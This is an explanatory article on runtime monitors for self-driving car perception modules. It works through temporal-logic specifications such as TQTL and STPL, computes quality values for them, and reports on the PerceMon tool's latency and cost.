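# Runtime monitors for perception modules in self-driving cars: checking the logical properties of one module's outputs, and what such checks miss

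## What does a perception module report, and what can a monitor check?

A self-driving car's perception system is the software that locates and classifies the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around the car and estimates how fast they are moving. It consists of perception modules, each of which turns sensor data or the outputs of other modules into a description of the surroundings. The rest of the driving software relies on that description, so if a pedestrian is missing from it, the car plans its path as if that person were not there.

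A runtime monitor for a perception module is a program that checks the module's outputs against stated rules while the car drives and reports violations. A typical rule is that a cyclist does not turn into a pedestrian from one instant to the next. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, explain why testing before release is often not enough. No test programme can cover every condition that a car will meet. Also, much of modern perception uses neural networks, which learn from examples, so there is no written definition of a pedestrian to test them against.

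### An example car

An example car has cameras, a lidar and a radar. Each kind of sensor has its own detector, a module that finds objects in that sensor's data. The detectors pass their lists of objects to a fusion module, which works out which entries refer to the same object and merges the lists into one. A tracker then follows each object through time and passes its results to prediction, which estimates where every road user will be in the next few seconds, and to planning, which chooses the car's path.

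This layout is close to that of Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. One difference is that Apollo tracks objects separately for each sensor before it fuses them. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) tested a set of monitors on Apollo in a simulator in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*.

Cameras record the light that objects reflect or give off. They can read road signs and the colour of a traffic light, but they work badly at night and in glare. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. A pulse that returns after 0.2 millionths of a second has travelled 60 metres, so it hit something 30 metres away. Many such measurements make a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture of the surfaces around the car. Radar sends out radio waves, and the shift in the frequency of the echo gives the speed at which an object approaches or recedes. According to *Integrating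 Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review of all three, heavy rain or fog can degrade lidar, while radar works in bad weather but its resolution is too coarse to classify objects in detail. Glare that hides a cyclist from the camera has no effect on the radar, so a monitor that compares the two can detect an error that the camera's output alone would not reveal.

The robotaxi company Waymo argues for fewer and larger models in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), and dismisses the industry's older arrangement of separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights as "modular spaghetti". Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single component, the sensor fusion encoder, that takes in camera, lidar and radar data together. It still produces an explicit list of objects, and Waymo counts it as an advantage that such lists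 allow correctness checks while the system runs. A monitor in this kind of car can therefore check the object list, but it may not have separate camera and lidar lists to compare unless the manufacturer also keeps independent detectors.

### One frame of output

A frame is the set of objects that a module reports at one instant. The example car's tracker might produce this one:

| Track identity | Class | Confidence | Box: position of centre | Box: length × width × height | Time stamp |
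|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | car | 0.94 | 22.0 m ahead, 3.1 m left | 4.5 × 1.8 × 1.5 m | 0.04 s |
| 2 | cyclist | 0.57 | 14.2 m ahead, 2.0 m right | 1.8 × 0.6 × 1.7 m | 0.04 s |
| 3 | pedestrian | 0.81 | 17.5 m ahead, 4.4 m right | 0.6 × 0.6 × 1.7 m | 0.04 s |

Track identity is the label a tracker uses to mark detections in different frames as the same object. Confidence is the score between 0 and 1 that a detector attaches to a detection and the tracker passes along. The box is a block that encloses the object.

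Most of these figures are made up, but the cyclist's class, score and time stamp are real. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, applied a camera detector to KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. At 0.04 seconds the detector labelled object 2 a cyclist, with a score of 0.57. One frame later it labelled the same object a pedestrian. Because a pedestrian walks at perhaps 5 km/h and a cyclist may ride at 20 km/h, this change would lead the prediction module to predict a different position for the same person.

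A score of 0.57 often does not mean a 57 per cent chance that the class is right. Many networks compute their scores with a function called softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each class's raw score and divides the result by the sum of these powers over all classes. The scores therefore add up to 1 whatever the picture shows. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. The network labelled around 4,000 of them as digits with scores between 0.95 and 1.

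### What stands in for the truth

With recordings, researchers can check the table against the ground truth, meaning what is really there. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) provides 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, with three-dimensional boxes that mark the objects in them. Even this ground truth has gaps in time, because the boxes exist for only two instants a second, while the cars' cameras took 12 images a second and their radars 13 readings (*CrossLiDAR*, 2026). This comparison is easier in a simulator, since the software that generates the scene also holds the exact position of every object.

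No such reference exists on the road. A monitor that could always locate the cyclist correctly would itself be a perfect perception system, and the car could use it instead of the module. Monitors therefore have to find errors indirectly, and Cheng and colleagues list the available ways to do so. Three of these check outputs against knowledge of the physical world, for consistency over time, and for agreement between sources.

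Some outputs cannot be correct, whatever is actually on the road. If the module reports the cyclist 14.2 metres ahead in one frame and 24.2 metres ahead in the next, the cyclist would have to cover 10 metres in 0.04 seconds, which is 900 km/h. A six-metre-long box around a cyclist is also wrong. Hekmatnejad and colleagues give two basic sanity checks of this sort: objects must not "teleport" between frames, and every three-dimensional box must contain at least one lidar point.

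Real objects also do not change class, and they seldom vanish from the middle of the view. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) turns this persistence into a rule for a camera. If the current frame contains an object with a confidence above 0.8, well away from the edges of the image, then the previous frame must contain it too, with a confidence above 0.7. The edge condition exempts objects that are just entering the view, but a child who steps out from behind a parked van would break the rule even if the detector worked perfectly. Engineers can write rules like this in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds always, eventually, next or until something else happens. They can also write them as model assertions, which are short programs over a model's inputs and outputs that return a score when an error looks likely.

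The longer a monitor waits for evidence, the farther the car travels before the alarm. Cheng and colleagues consider a module that runs at 10 frames a second. At 50 km/h a car covers 1.4 metres per frame, so it travels about seven metres before a monitor that needs five frames can raise an alarm.

The remaining substitute for the truth is another module's output. If the lidar detector reports three objects in an area where the camera detector reports two, at least one is wrong. A cross-module check like this compares the outputs of two or more modules, while a single-module check reads the outputs of only one. Comparing the two detectors does not show which one is wrong, and, as Antonante and colleagues point out, the check may pass when both miss the same object.

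None of these methods can confirm that an output is right. If the tracker reports the cyclist steadily and at a sensible speed, but three metres from where she is, its output may still satisfy every rule about physics and continuity.

### Ways of being wrong

A failure mode is a named way in which a module or output can be wrong. Four failure modes cover most errors in a list of objects. The list can omit an object that is there (a missed object), include one that is not (a ghost object), or give a real object the wrong position or the wrong class. Cheng and colleagues add the wrong size. Position errors need a threshold, which Antonante and colleagues set at 2.5 metres. They also group missed and ghost objects as "misdetection". This suits their test, which counts the objects in two lists and so can't distinguish a ghost object in one from a missed object in the other.

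Even good detectors miss objects fairly often. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) examined CenterPoint, a well-known lidar detector, on nuScenes recordings. They looked only at a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car, and counted a miss when a labelled road user had no detection of the right class within 3 metres. Of 6,019 test frames, 918 (about 15 per cent) contained at least one miss. How much an error matters depends on the object. Antonante and colleagues contrast misjudging the position of a car on the far side of a divided highway with failing to detect a pedestrian directly ahead.

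Failures in a module cause the wrong entries in its output. For example, the camera detector may receive an image unlike anything in its training data, or the fusion module may match the wrong entries and merge two people into one. Antonante and colleagues distinguish module failures from output failures for practical reasons. A monitor can read an output directly but can rarely measure whether the module that produced it is failing. The two kinds of failure also matter to different users, since the car has to identify unreliable information during the drive, while a designer or regulator needs to find out after a crash which module went wrong.

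A module can fail in this sense, by producing a wrong output, even when its code runs to the end, its hardware works, and the output arrives on time. Ferreira and colleagues describe a network trained to label street scenes on a data set whose classes did not include dogs, so it cannot correctly label a dog crossing the road. Ordinary software diagnostics, which look for crashed programs and missing data, would not detect this error.

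Fault detection means establishing that something is wrong, and fault identification means establishing which part is wrong. Antonante and colleagues represent the state of the system as a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each failure mode and a 1 wherever that failure is occurring. Detection is then determining whether the list contains any 1, and identification is finding where the 1s are. In their model of Apollo, four modules have one failure mode each and four outputs have three each, which makes 16 entries and 65,536 conceivable combinations. Identification has to pick the right combination. The extra work can be worthwhile, because a car may have to slow down or stop if its monitor detects only that something is wrong. If the monitor identifies the camera detector as faulty, the car might be able to carry on for a while with lidar and radar.

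### Reading the outputs or reading the network

All the checks described so far treat the module as a black box, using its outputs but not its internal workings. Antonante and colleagues chose this approach because perception systems combine neural networks with older, hand-designed methods, and a black-box monitor can cover both. Sometimes there is little choice, as in Apollo, which takes its radar detections as the radar unit reports them, so the software has no network to inspect.

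Internal monitors look inside the network, and some estimate its uncertainty. A popular technique, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network several times on the same image, each time with a random part of the network switched off, and measures how much the outputs differ. Ferreira and colleagues judge that uncertainty methods are either too slow for a moving car or not reliable enough for safety decisions, though they expect this could change. Other internal monitors read the network's activations, the intermediate numbers that its layers compute.

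*TRIM* is a recent example. Yatbaz and colleagues condense CenterPoint's activations into a few statistics per frame (averages, spreads, extremes) and feed the statistics from four frames to a small second network, which estimates whether the detector has just missed something. Given one frame with a miss and one without, the monitor scores the frame with the miss higher about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. When set to catch 95 per cent of the frames with a miss, it also raises a false alarm on 76 per cent of the frames without one. That is far too many for a car that brakes at every alarm, and the researchers offer *TRIM* as a lightweight supporting signal, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

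The detector's own confidence was even worse at warning of missed objects, scoring 44 per cent on the same measure, which is below guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues suspect this is because frames with a miss tend to be crowded, and a crowded frame is more likely to contain at least one object with a very high score. A missed object may also have no row in the table, and so no confidence score to check.

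An alarm from *TRIM* applies to the whole frame and does not locate the missing object. A broken output rule gives an engineer more detail, for example that object 2 was labeled a cyclist at 0.04 seconds and a pedestrian one frame later.

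## How is a requirement on detections written as a formula?

A program cannot check the rule that a cyclist does not turn into a pedestrian until someone decides whether a label with a confidence of 0.3 counts, how long the label has to last, and how the rule applies if the cyclist rides out of view. A specification is a rule about outputs written precisely enough for a machine to check. Temporal logic is one language for writing specifications, and researchers have extended it several times to fit the object lists of a perception module.

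### Statements about time

A temporal logic starts from statements that are true or false in a single frame, such as "the module reports a cyclist". Operators then carry these statements to other frames. If p and q are two such statements, the main operators are:

| Operator | Symbol | True in the current frame if |
|---|---|---|
| Always | □p | p is true in this frame and in every later one |
| Eventually | ◇p | p is true in this frame or in some later one |
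| Next | ○p | p is true in the next frame |
| Previous | ⊖p | p was true in the frame before |
| Until | p U q | q is true in this frame or a later one, and p is true in every frame before that |

Suppose a recording has five frames, numbered 0 to 4. Let p mean that the module reports a cyclist, which it does in frames 0, 1 and 2, and let q mean that the cyclist's box touches the edge of the image, which happens only in frame 2. In frame 0, ○p is true, but □p is false because the module doesn't report the cyclist in frames 3 and 4. The formula p U q is also true in frame 0, since the module reports the cyclist in every frame until her box touches the edge. In frame 3, ⊖p is true, but ◇q is false because q held only in an earlier frame.

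The connectives ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and ⇒ ("implies") join these pieces. An implication p ⇒ q is false only when p is true and q is false, so it means the same as ¬p ∨ q. Some operators are shorthand for others. For example, "always p" means the same as "not eventually not p".

A first attempt at the cyclist rule could be □(cyclist ⇒ ○cyclist), meaning that whenever a frame contains a cyclist, the next frame does too. But Hekmatnejad and colleagues define ○p as false when there is no next frame, so the rule fails on every recording that ends with a cyclist in view. A weak version of "next", which is true at the end of a recording, fixes this.

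Definitions of "until" differ too. In "p until q", Hekmatnejad and colleagues allow p to be false in the frame where q becomes true, while Balakrishnan and colleagues require p to be true in that frame. The formula "the cyclist is away from the edge until she is at the edge" can be true under the first definition but never under the second, because she can't be both away from the edge and at it in the same frame. An engineer who moves a formula from one tool to another has to check such details.

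### Why a fixed set of signals is not enough

Signal Temporal Logic (STL) adds numbers and time limits to these operators. A signal is a quantity with a value at every moment, such as the car's speed. The STL formula □(speed > 50 ⇒ ◇[0,3] speed ≤ 50) means that whenever the car exceeds 50 km/h, its speed returns to 50 or below within three seconds. Engineers widely use STL to test and monitor control systems, where the signals are known in advance.

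The number of objects in a frame is not known in advance. Giving each object its own signals (class 1, confidence 1, class 2, confidence 2 and so on) only works for a fixed number of objects, as Balakrishnan and colleagues explain. If the formula covers three objects and a pedestrian appears as a fourth, no part of the formula applies to the pedestrian. Reserving signals for 50 objects would raise the limit but make the formula very long. For example, a rule about which objects may overlap would need 1,225 copies, one for each pair.

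STL also cannot compare objects in different frames. If the cyclist is second in the list and the car listed above her drives away, she moves up to first. A formula about the second object then compares her in the earlier frame with whichever object is second in the later one.

### Objects, frozen moments and attributes

Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) dates from 2018 and works directly on object lists. The patent application *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fainekos, Amor and colleagues, 2020) gives its full grammar. Each detection is a record with an identity, a class, a confidence and a box. C(x, id) is the class of object id in frame x, and P(x, id) is its confidence.

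TQTL adds quantifiers over the objects in a frame. ∀id means "for every object in the frame", and ∃id means "for at least one object in the frame". The monitor evaluates these quantifiers over the identities in the frame, so the same formula works for any number of objects.

It also adds a way to refer back to an earlier frame. The expression "x." stores the current frame's number in the variable x, and the rest of the formula can use x even when it describes later frames. A quantifier followed by @x ranges over the objects in frame x.

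With these additions Fainekos and colleagues can state the cyclist rule exactly. If an object is a cyclist with a confidence above 0.7, it must still be a cyclist, with a confidence above 0.6, for the next five frames:

```
□ x. ∀id@x. ( C(x, id) = cyclist ∧ P(x, id) > 0.7
      ⇒ □ y. ( x ≤ y ≤ x + 5
            ⇒ C(y, id) = cyclist ∧ P(y, id) > 0.6 ) )
```

The first line picks out, in every frame x, each object classified as a cyclist with a confidence above 0.7. The second line covers every frame y from x onwards, and the condition x ≤ y ≤ x + 5 limits these to x and the next five frames. The last line gives the test that the object must pass in each of them. The second threshold is lower than the first, so a cyclist's confidence can vary between, say, 0.65 and 0.72 without breaking the rule.

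The formula works only if the tracker gives an object the same identity in frames x and y. Fainekos and colleagues assume this, and matched the objects by hand in their recordings.

### From true or false to a number

A plain verdict of "violated" does not distinguish a cyclist whose confidence dips to 0.59 from one whose confidence drops to 0.50. TQTL therefore assigns each formula a number, called its quality value. The formula holds if the value is above zero and fails if it is zero or below. Fainekos and colleagues build the value up from the smallest parts:

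| Part of the formula | Quality value |
|---|---|
| Class test, such as C = cyclist | +∞ if the class matches; −∞ if it does not, or if the object is missing |
| Confidence test, such as P > 0.6 | the confidence minus 0.6; −∞ if the object is missing |
| Time condition, such as y ≤ x + 5 | +∞ if true, −∞ if false |
| ¬p | the value of p with its sign reversed |
| p ∧ q | the smaller of the two values |
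| p ∨ q | the larger of the two values |
| p ⇒ q | the larger of minus p and q |
| ∀id and □ | the smallest value over all objects, or over all frames from the current one on |
| ∃id and ◇ | the largest value over all objects, or over all frames from the current one on |

In a made-up example, the tracker reports one object as a cyclist in all six frames, with confidences of 0.82, 0.78, 0.71, 0.66, 0.55 and 0.69. The confidence in frame 0 is above 0.7, so the rule applies, and the if-part has the value 0.82 − 0.7 = 0.12. For the then-part, the monitor subtracts 0.6 from each confidence, which gives 0.22, 0.18, 0.11, 0.06, −0.05 and 0.09, and takes the smallest, −0.05. The class tests all have the value +∞, so they never determine the minimum. The value of the implication is the larger of −0.12, which is the negated if-part, and −0.05. The result is −0.05, which is negative, so frame 0 violates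 the rule.

The other frames work in the same way, except that their five-frame windows run past the end of the recording and include only the frames that exist:

| Frame | Confidence | If-part: confidence − 0.7 | Then-part: smallest (confidence − 0.6) in the window | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.12 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.08 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.01 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
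| 3 | 0.66 | −0.04 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.55 | −0.15 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.69 | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The □ at the start of the formula takes the smallest value in the last column, so the whole recording has a quality value of −0.05. This means that the confidence in frame 4 was 0.05 too low.

Other values are harder to interpret. Frame 2 violates the rule because of the same dip in frame 4, yet its value is only −0.01. The value is this close to zero because the rule would not have applied to frame 2 if the confidence in that frame had been just below 0.70.

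If the tracker had labelled the object a pedestrian in frame 4, the then-part for frame 0 would be −∞. The implication would still take the larger of −0.12 and −∞, so the recording would have a value of −0.12. It would have the same value if the object were still labelled a cyclist but the confidence dipped to 0.48. For a car that has to predict where this person is going, the change of class may be a much worse error than the dip in confidence. The sign of the quality value reliably shows whether the rule holds, but its size is a poor measure of how serious a violation is.

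### Boxes as sets of points

TQTL has no operators that treat boxes as areas. Hekmatnejad and colleagues consider this a major limitation because it rules out requirements about overlap and about one object hiding another. Two other languages remove this limitation. Balakrishnan and colleagues' monitoring tool, PerceMon, uses Spatio-Temporal Quality Logic (STQL), and Hekmatnejad and colleagues developed Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL).

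Both languages treat a box as a set of points, which in a camera image are the pixels inside the box. In STPL, σ(id) is the set of points for object id. The symbol ⊓ gives the points that two sets share, and ⊔ gives the points in either. The operator ∃ˢ ("spatially exists") is true if a set contains at least one point, so ∃ˢ(σ(1) ⊓ σ(2)) is true exactly when the boxes of objects 1 and 2 overlap.

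Formulas can also use measurements, such as the area of a set, the distance between two boxes, or the position of a box's edges and centre. One of PerceMon's rules requires an object's box to overlap with its box in the previous frame by at least 30 per cent. Suppose a cyclist's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels high, with an area of 4,000 pixels. If it moves 10 pixels sideways between frames, the two boxes share 3,000 pixels, or 75 per cent. If it moves 30 pixels, they share only 25 per cent, which breaks the rule. Balakrishnan and colleagues chose this rule because a tracker that relies on overlap may confuse two objects when boxes jump too far.

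STPL can also combine sets over time. ◇ˢσ(id) is the union of the areas that an object's box covers in the current frame and all later ones, and □ˢσ(id) is their intersection. If the two are equal, the box has neither moved nor changed size. Hekmatnejad and colleagues use this to express in one short formula that every other car keeps the same position relative to the monitored car.

TQTL writes the frame into each function, as in P(y, id), but STPL leaves it out. In STPL, a variable introduced with @x refers to the object as it was in frame x, while a variable introduced without @ refers to the object in the frame being evaluated. STPL formulas therefore often use two variables for one object. For example, one rule says that no car's bounding box may grow, which would mean that no car is getting closer. The formula compares Area(Id1) in frame x with Area(Id2) in a later frame, on the condition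 that Id1 = Id2.

Neither STQL as Balakrishnan and colleagues define it nor STPL uses the quality values of TQTL. Their formulas are simply true or false.

### Three published rules, symbol by symbol

PerceMon's rule for consistent detections requires a confident object, well away from the edges of the image, to have been there in the previous frame too. With a few parts spelled out in words, the formula that Balakrishnan and colleagues give looks like this:

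```
∀id1@f. ( confident ∧ inside ⇒ ⊖ existed )

confident:  P(id1) > 0.8
inside:     top edge > c1 ∧ bottom edge < c2
            ∧ left edge > c3 ∧ right edge < c4
existed:    ∃id2. ( id1 = id2 ∧ P(id2) > 0.7 )
```

The edges are the sides of the object's box, given as pixel positions counted from the top left corner of the image. For example, Balakrishnan and colleagues write the top edge as Lon(id1, TM), where Lon is a vertical position and TM is the top of the box. If the image is 1,200 pixels wide and 400 high, and the engineer wants a 50-pixel border, then c1 and c3 are 50, c2 is 350 and c4 is 1,150. The symbol ⊖ applies the last part of the formula to the previous frame, where ∃id2 means that some object has the same identity and a confidence above 0.7. The formula needs no □ at the front because PerceMon evaluates it again for each new frame.

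This rule does not use the function C, so an object classified as a cyclist in one frame and a pedestrian in the next still satisfies the rule, as long as the tracker keeps the object's identity and the confidence stays high.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues cover the class in what they call Requirement 1: a new object must get a class within one second and then keep it until it disappears. A direct translation into STPL has two parts, with "none" as the class of an object that the module has not yet classified:

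```
□ ∀Id1@x. ( C(Id1) = none
      ⇒ ◇ ( τ − x ≤ 1 ∧ ∃Id2. ( Id1 = Id2 ∧ C(Id2) ≠ none ) ) )

□ ∀Id1@x. ( C(Id1) ≠ none
      ⇒ □ ∀Id2. ( Id1 = Id2 ⇒ C(Id2) = C(Id1) ) )
```

Here τ is the time of the frame being evaluated, so τ − x is the time in seconds since the frozen frame. The upper formula means that an object with no class must get one within a second. The lower formula means that once an object has a class, any object with the same identity in a later frame must have that class too. The cyclist from the KITTI recording, whose label changed to pedestrian in frame 2, violates the lower formula.

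The formula needs no separate symbol for "until it disappears." Once the object is gone, no Id2 in the frame equals Id1, so the condition before ⇒ is false for every Id2 and the formula holds. Replacing "∀Id2 … ⇒" with "∃Id2 … ∧" would require the object to be present in every later frame.

The translation is stricter than the sentence in one case. If a tracker loses a cyclist and later gives the cyclist's old identity to a pedestrian, the lower formula fails, whereas a reader of the sentence would probably count the pedestrian as a new object. When writing the formula, the engineer must decide whether reusing an identity in this way should count as a violation.

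Requirement 15 covers objects that disappear. It works forwards in time, so if an object detected with high confidence vanishes away from the image border, another object must be hiding it. PerceMon's consistency rule starts from the objects in the current frame and goes back, so it does not apply to a pedestrian in the frame where she is missing. That rule is violated only if she is detected again with high confidence.

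```
□ ∀Id1@x. ( confident ∧ inside ∧ ○ gone ⇒ hidden )

confident:  P(Id1) > 0.8
inside:     the box is away from all four borders, as in PerceMon's rule
gone:       ∀Id2. ( Id1 ≠ Id2 )
hidden:     ∃Id3. ∃Id4. ( Id1 ≠ Id3 ∧ Id1 = Id4
            ∧ ∃ˢ( (σ(Id4) ⊓ σ(Id3)) ⊔ (σ(Id4) ⊓ ○ˢσ(Id3)) ) )
```

The "gone" part means that every object in the frame has an identity other than Id1, and the ○ in front of it applies this condition to the next frame. In "hidden", Id4 is the vanishing object and Id3 is some other object. The last line is true if their boxes overlap in the current frame, or if the other object's box in the next frame (○ˢσ(Id3)) overlaps the vanishing object's current box. The second possibility matters when a fast van is beside the pedestrian in one frame and in front of her in the next.

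Overlap in a camera image only approximates hiding. A van parked behind the pedestrian overlaps with her box just as much as a van in front of her, so her disappearance would satisfy the formula even though the van could not have hidden her. A stricter rule would also need to compare the two objects' distances from the camera. Hekmatnejad and colleagues offer a simpler version that only requires the centres of the two boxes to be close together, but they consider it less realistic.

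Few engineers are used to writing formulas like these. Hekmatnejad and colleagues point to PyFoReL, a language modelled on Python that lets users write STPL requirements in a more familiar form.

### Choosing and relaxing the thresholds

The engineer who writes a rule also chooses its thresholds. Balakrishnan and colleagues use 0.8 and 0.7 without deriving them from any measurement of risk, and they give no values for the border constants c1 to c4. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest that carmakers and their suppliers could use formulas to agree on what a perception system must achieve. They ask, for example, whether a camera's classifier should correctly classify every object within lidar range or every object above a certain size in pixels. *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, a summary of a research project on these languages, adds the question of how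 many frames a misclassification may last.

Small changes to a threshold can reverse a verdict. In the worked example, lowering the second threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 changes the recording's quality value from −0.05 to +0.05. Raising the first threshold from 0.7 to 0.85 also makes the recording pass, but only because the cyclist's confidence never gets that high, so the rule no longer applies to her.

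Another way to relax a rule is to allow some exceptions. For a perception system that cannot meet Requirement 1, Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest requiring the right class in at least four frames out of five. In the worked example, the cyclist's confidence would have to be above 0.6 in at least four of the five frames after frame 0. The confidences in those frames are 0.78, 0.71, 0.66, 0.55 and 0.69, so four pass and frame 0 no longer violates the rule.

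These languages have no symbol for "at least four of". An engineer can write it as five alternatives joined by ∨, each requiring a different four of the five frames to pass. In TQTL, the quality value of this then-part is the second-smallest of the five margins, which here is 0.06. The formula grows quickly for longer windows, and "eight out of ten" needs 45 alternatives.

The relaxed rule allows a brief flicker, which is usually its purpose, but two bad frames in a row still break it. It also allows a detector to be wrong in every fifth frame for the whole drive, and it treats a bad frame the same whether the frame contains a cyclist at 0.55 or a pedestrian at 0.95.

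Fainekos and colleagues had a recording with two bad frames in a row, in which the detector reported a pedestrian where the cyclist was. They relaxed the rule by accepting the wrong class under certain conditions. In each of the five frames, the object must either still be a cyclist above 0.6, or there must be a pedestrian above 0.6 whose box centre is less than 40 pixels from where the cyclist's was in frame x:

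```
unchanged ∨ ∃id2@y. ( relabelled ∧ near )

unchanged:   C(y, id1) = cyclist ∧ P(y, id1) > 0.6
relabelled:  C(y, id2) = pedestrian ∧ P(y, id2) > 0.6
near:        dist(x, y, id1, id2) < 40
```

The recording satisfies this version. But its quality value is harder to interpret, because the formula compares margins in pixels with margins in confidence. If the pedestrian is 30 pixels away, the distance test has a margin of 10, while the margin of a confidence test cannot exceed 0.4. The value of an "and" is the smaller of its two margins, so a high confidence of 0.9 would count as a narrower pass than a distance of 39 pixels.

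Whether the relaxed rule is acceptable depends on the module that uses the detections. Fainekos and colleagues propose it for a car whose motion prediction can handle an object whose label changes from cyclist to pedestrian and back. If the prediction module assumes walking speed as soon as the label changes to pedestrian, the original rule is safer.

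## How is the formula evaluated while the car drives, and what has it found?

The worked examples so far used offline monitoring, which checks a finished recording, so the monitor can look up any frame it needs. In a moving car, online monitoring checks each frame as it arrives, and a rule about the next five frames refers to frames that do not exist yet. PerceMon, the tool by Balakrishnan and colleagues, works online.

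### Keeping the last few frames

PerceMon can receive its data through the Robot Operating System (ROS), a messaging layer that many robots use. A detector or tracker publishes its object list on a named channel, and the monitor subscribes to that channel, so the monitor doesn't need access to the module's code.

The monitor stores incoming frames in a buffer and drops the oldest frame when the buffer is full. The formula determines how long the buffer must be. Balakrishnan and colleagues call the number of past frames that a formula needs its history, and the number of later frames its horizon. The buffer has to hold both, plus the frame under evaluation. At 10 frames a second, this gives:

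| Rule | History | Horizon | Buffer | Wait for a full verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A confident object was already there in the previous frame | 1 | 0 | 2 frames | none |
| An object that vanishes in the next frame must be hidden | 0 | 1 | 2 frames | 0.1 s |
| A cyclist stays a cyclist for the next five frames | 0 | 5 | 6 frames | 0.5 s |
| A new object gets a class within one second | 0 | 10 | 11 frames | 1 s |

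To evaluate a quantifier, the monitor tries each object in the frame in turn. Suppose the buffer for the rule about confident objects holds these two frames, and all three objects are well away from the edges of the image:

| Object | Confidence in the previous frame | Confidence in the new frame |
|---|---|---|
| 1, car | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 2, cyclist | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| 3, pedestrian | 0.81 | 0.78 |

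The monitor starts with object 1. Its confidence is above 0.8, so the monitor searches the previous frame for an object with the same identity and a confidence above 0.7, and finds one. Object 2 is also above 0.8 in the new frame, but it breaks the rule because its confidence in the previous frame was only 0.57 and no other object there had the same identity. The rule does not apply to object 3, whose confidence is below 0.8. Because the rule has to hold for every object, object 2 alone triggers the alarm. The alarm comes one frame after the low-confidence detection, when the detector's confidence is high again.

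### Waiting for later frames

With a five-frame horizon, the monitor cannot confirm that a frame satisfies the cyclist rule until five frames later. At 10 frames a second, that takes 0.5 seconds, during which a car at 15 metres a second (54 km/h) travels 7.5 metres. At 25 frames a second, the delay shrinks to 0.2 seconds and the distance to three metres, but the rule also becomes weaker, because the cyclist has to stay classified as a cyclist for only 0.2 seconds.

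In principle, a monitor can detect a violation before frame 5, because all five later frames have to pass and one bad frame is enough to break the rule. If the tracker first reports a cyclist with high confidence in frame 0 and labels her a pedestrian in frame 1, waiting for frame 5 delays detection by 0.4 seconds, during which the car travels six metres. To avoid this delay, a monitor needs three possible answers: obeyed, broken and not yet decided. Balakrishnan and colleagues do not describe such early verdicts for PerceMon.

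Waiting loses less time for an object the tracker has followed for a while. Suppose the cyclist has been above 0.7 since frame 0 and her label changes in frame 20. This breaks the rule for frame 15, whose window ends at frame 20, so even a monitor that always waits for the full window raises the alarm at once. The long wait affects road users who have only just appeared, often when the car has the least time to react.

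Rules with "eventually" work the other way round. If a new object must get a class within one second, the monitor can confirm that the rule holds as soon as a class arrives, but it has to wait the full second to report a violation.

Engineers can often remove the wait by rewriting a rule to refer to past frames instead of future ones. For example, they can require that an object classified as a cyclist with confidence above 0.7 in any of the last five frames is still classified as a cyclist with confidence above 0.6 now. This catches the same errors in the frame where they happen. Hekmatnejad and colleagues consider operators about the past particularly relevant to online monitoring.

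Some rules have no finite horizon. Under the second half of Requirement 1, an object must keep its class until it disappears, which could be hundreds of frames later, so no buffer is certain to be long enough. Comparing each object's class with its class in the previous frame needs only two frames and catches most of the same errors, but it misses a class change if the object vanishes for a few frames before coming back.

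### The cost of more objects

A rule with two object variables, such as the one about confident objects, may require the monitor to try every pair of objects. With 10 objects in each frame, that makes 100 pairs. A third variable raises the number of combinations to 1,000, and a fourth to 10,000. Balakrishnan and colleagues are referring to this growth when they describe the running time as exponential in the number of objects that the quantifiers refer to. Any one rule has a fixed number of variables, so in heavier traffic its running time grows as a power of the number of objects (the square for two variables, the cube for three).

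They measured the cost in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A camera detector called YOLO found the objects in each simulated image. A tracker of the SORT type then predicted where each object would be next and matched the new detections to these predictions. The researchers wrote two scenarios around situations in which neural networks often fail. In one, a cyclist crosses a badly lit road after sunset. In the other, a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly steps into the road. They added between one and 10 other vehicles to each scenario and recorded how long PerceMon took per frame:

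| Average number of objects | Confident object was there before | Box overlaps its previous position by 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 microseconds | 7.3 microseconds |
| 5 | 14 microseconds | 23 microseconds |
| 10 | 540 microseconds | 630 microseconds |

Even 540 microseconds is only about half a per cent of the time between frames at 10 frames a second. However, three measurements are too few to predict how long evaluation would take at a busy crossing with 50 pedestrians. Going from five objects to 10 quadruples the number of pairs, but the time for the first rule rose almost 40-fold, and the researchers do not explain why.

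The paper reports these times, but not how often the monitors raised an alarm when YOLO lost the cyclist or the pedestrian, or how often they raised false alarms. The test therefore shows that PerceMon is fast enough for short rules in light traffic, but it does not show how useful its alarms are.

### The cost of more frozen frames

Formulas can also take much more computation to check when they refer to several moments at once. Hekmatnejad and colleagues point out that monitoring their full perception logic, STPL, is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. No known method solves all such problems in time that is limited in the same way.

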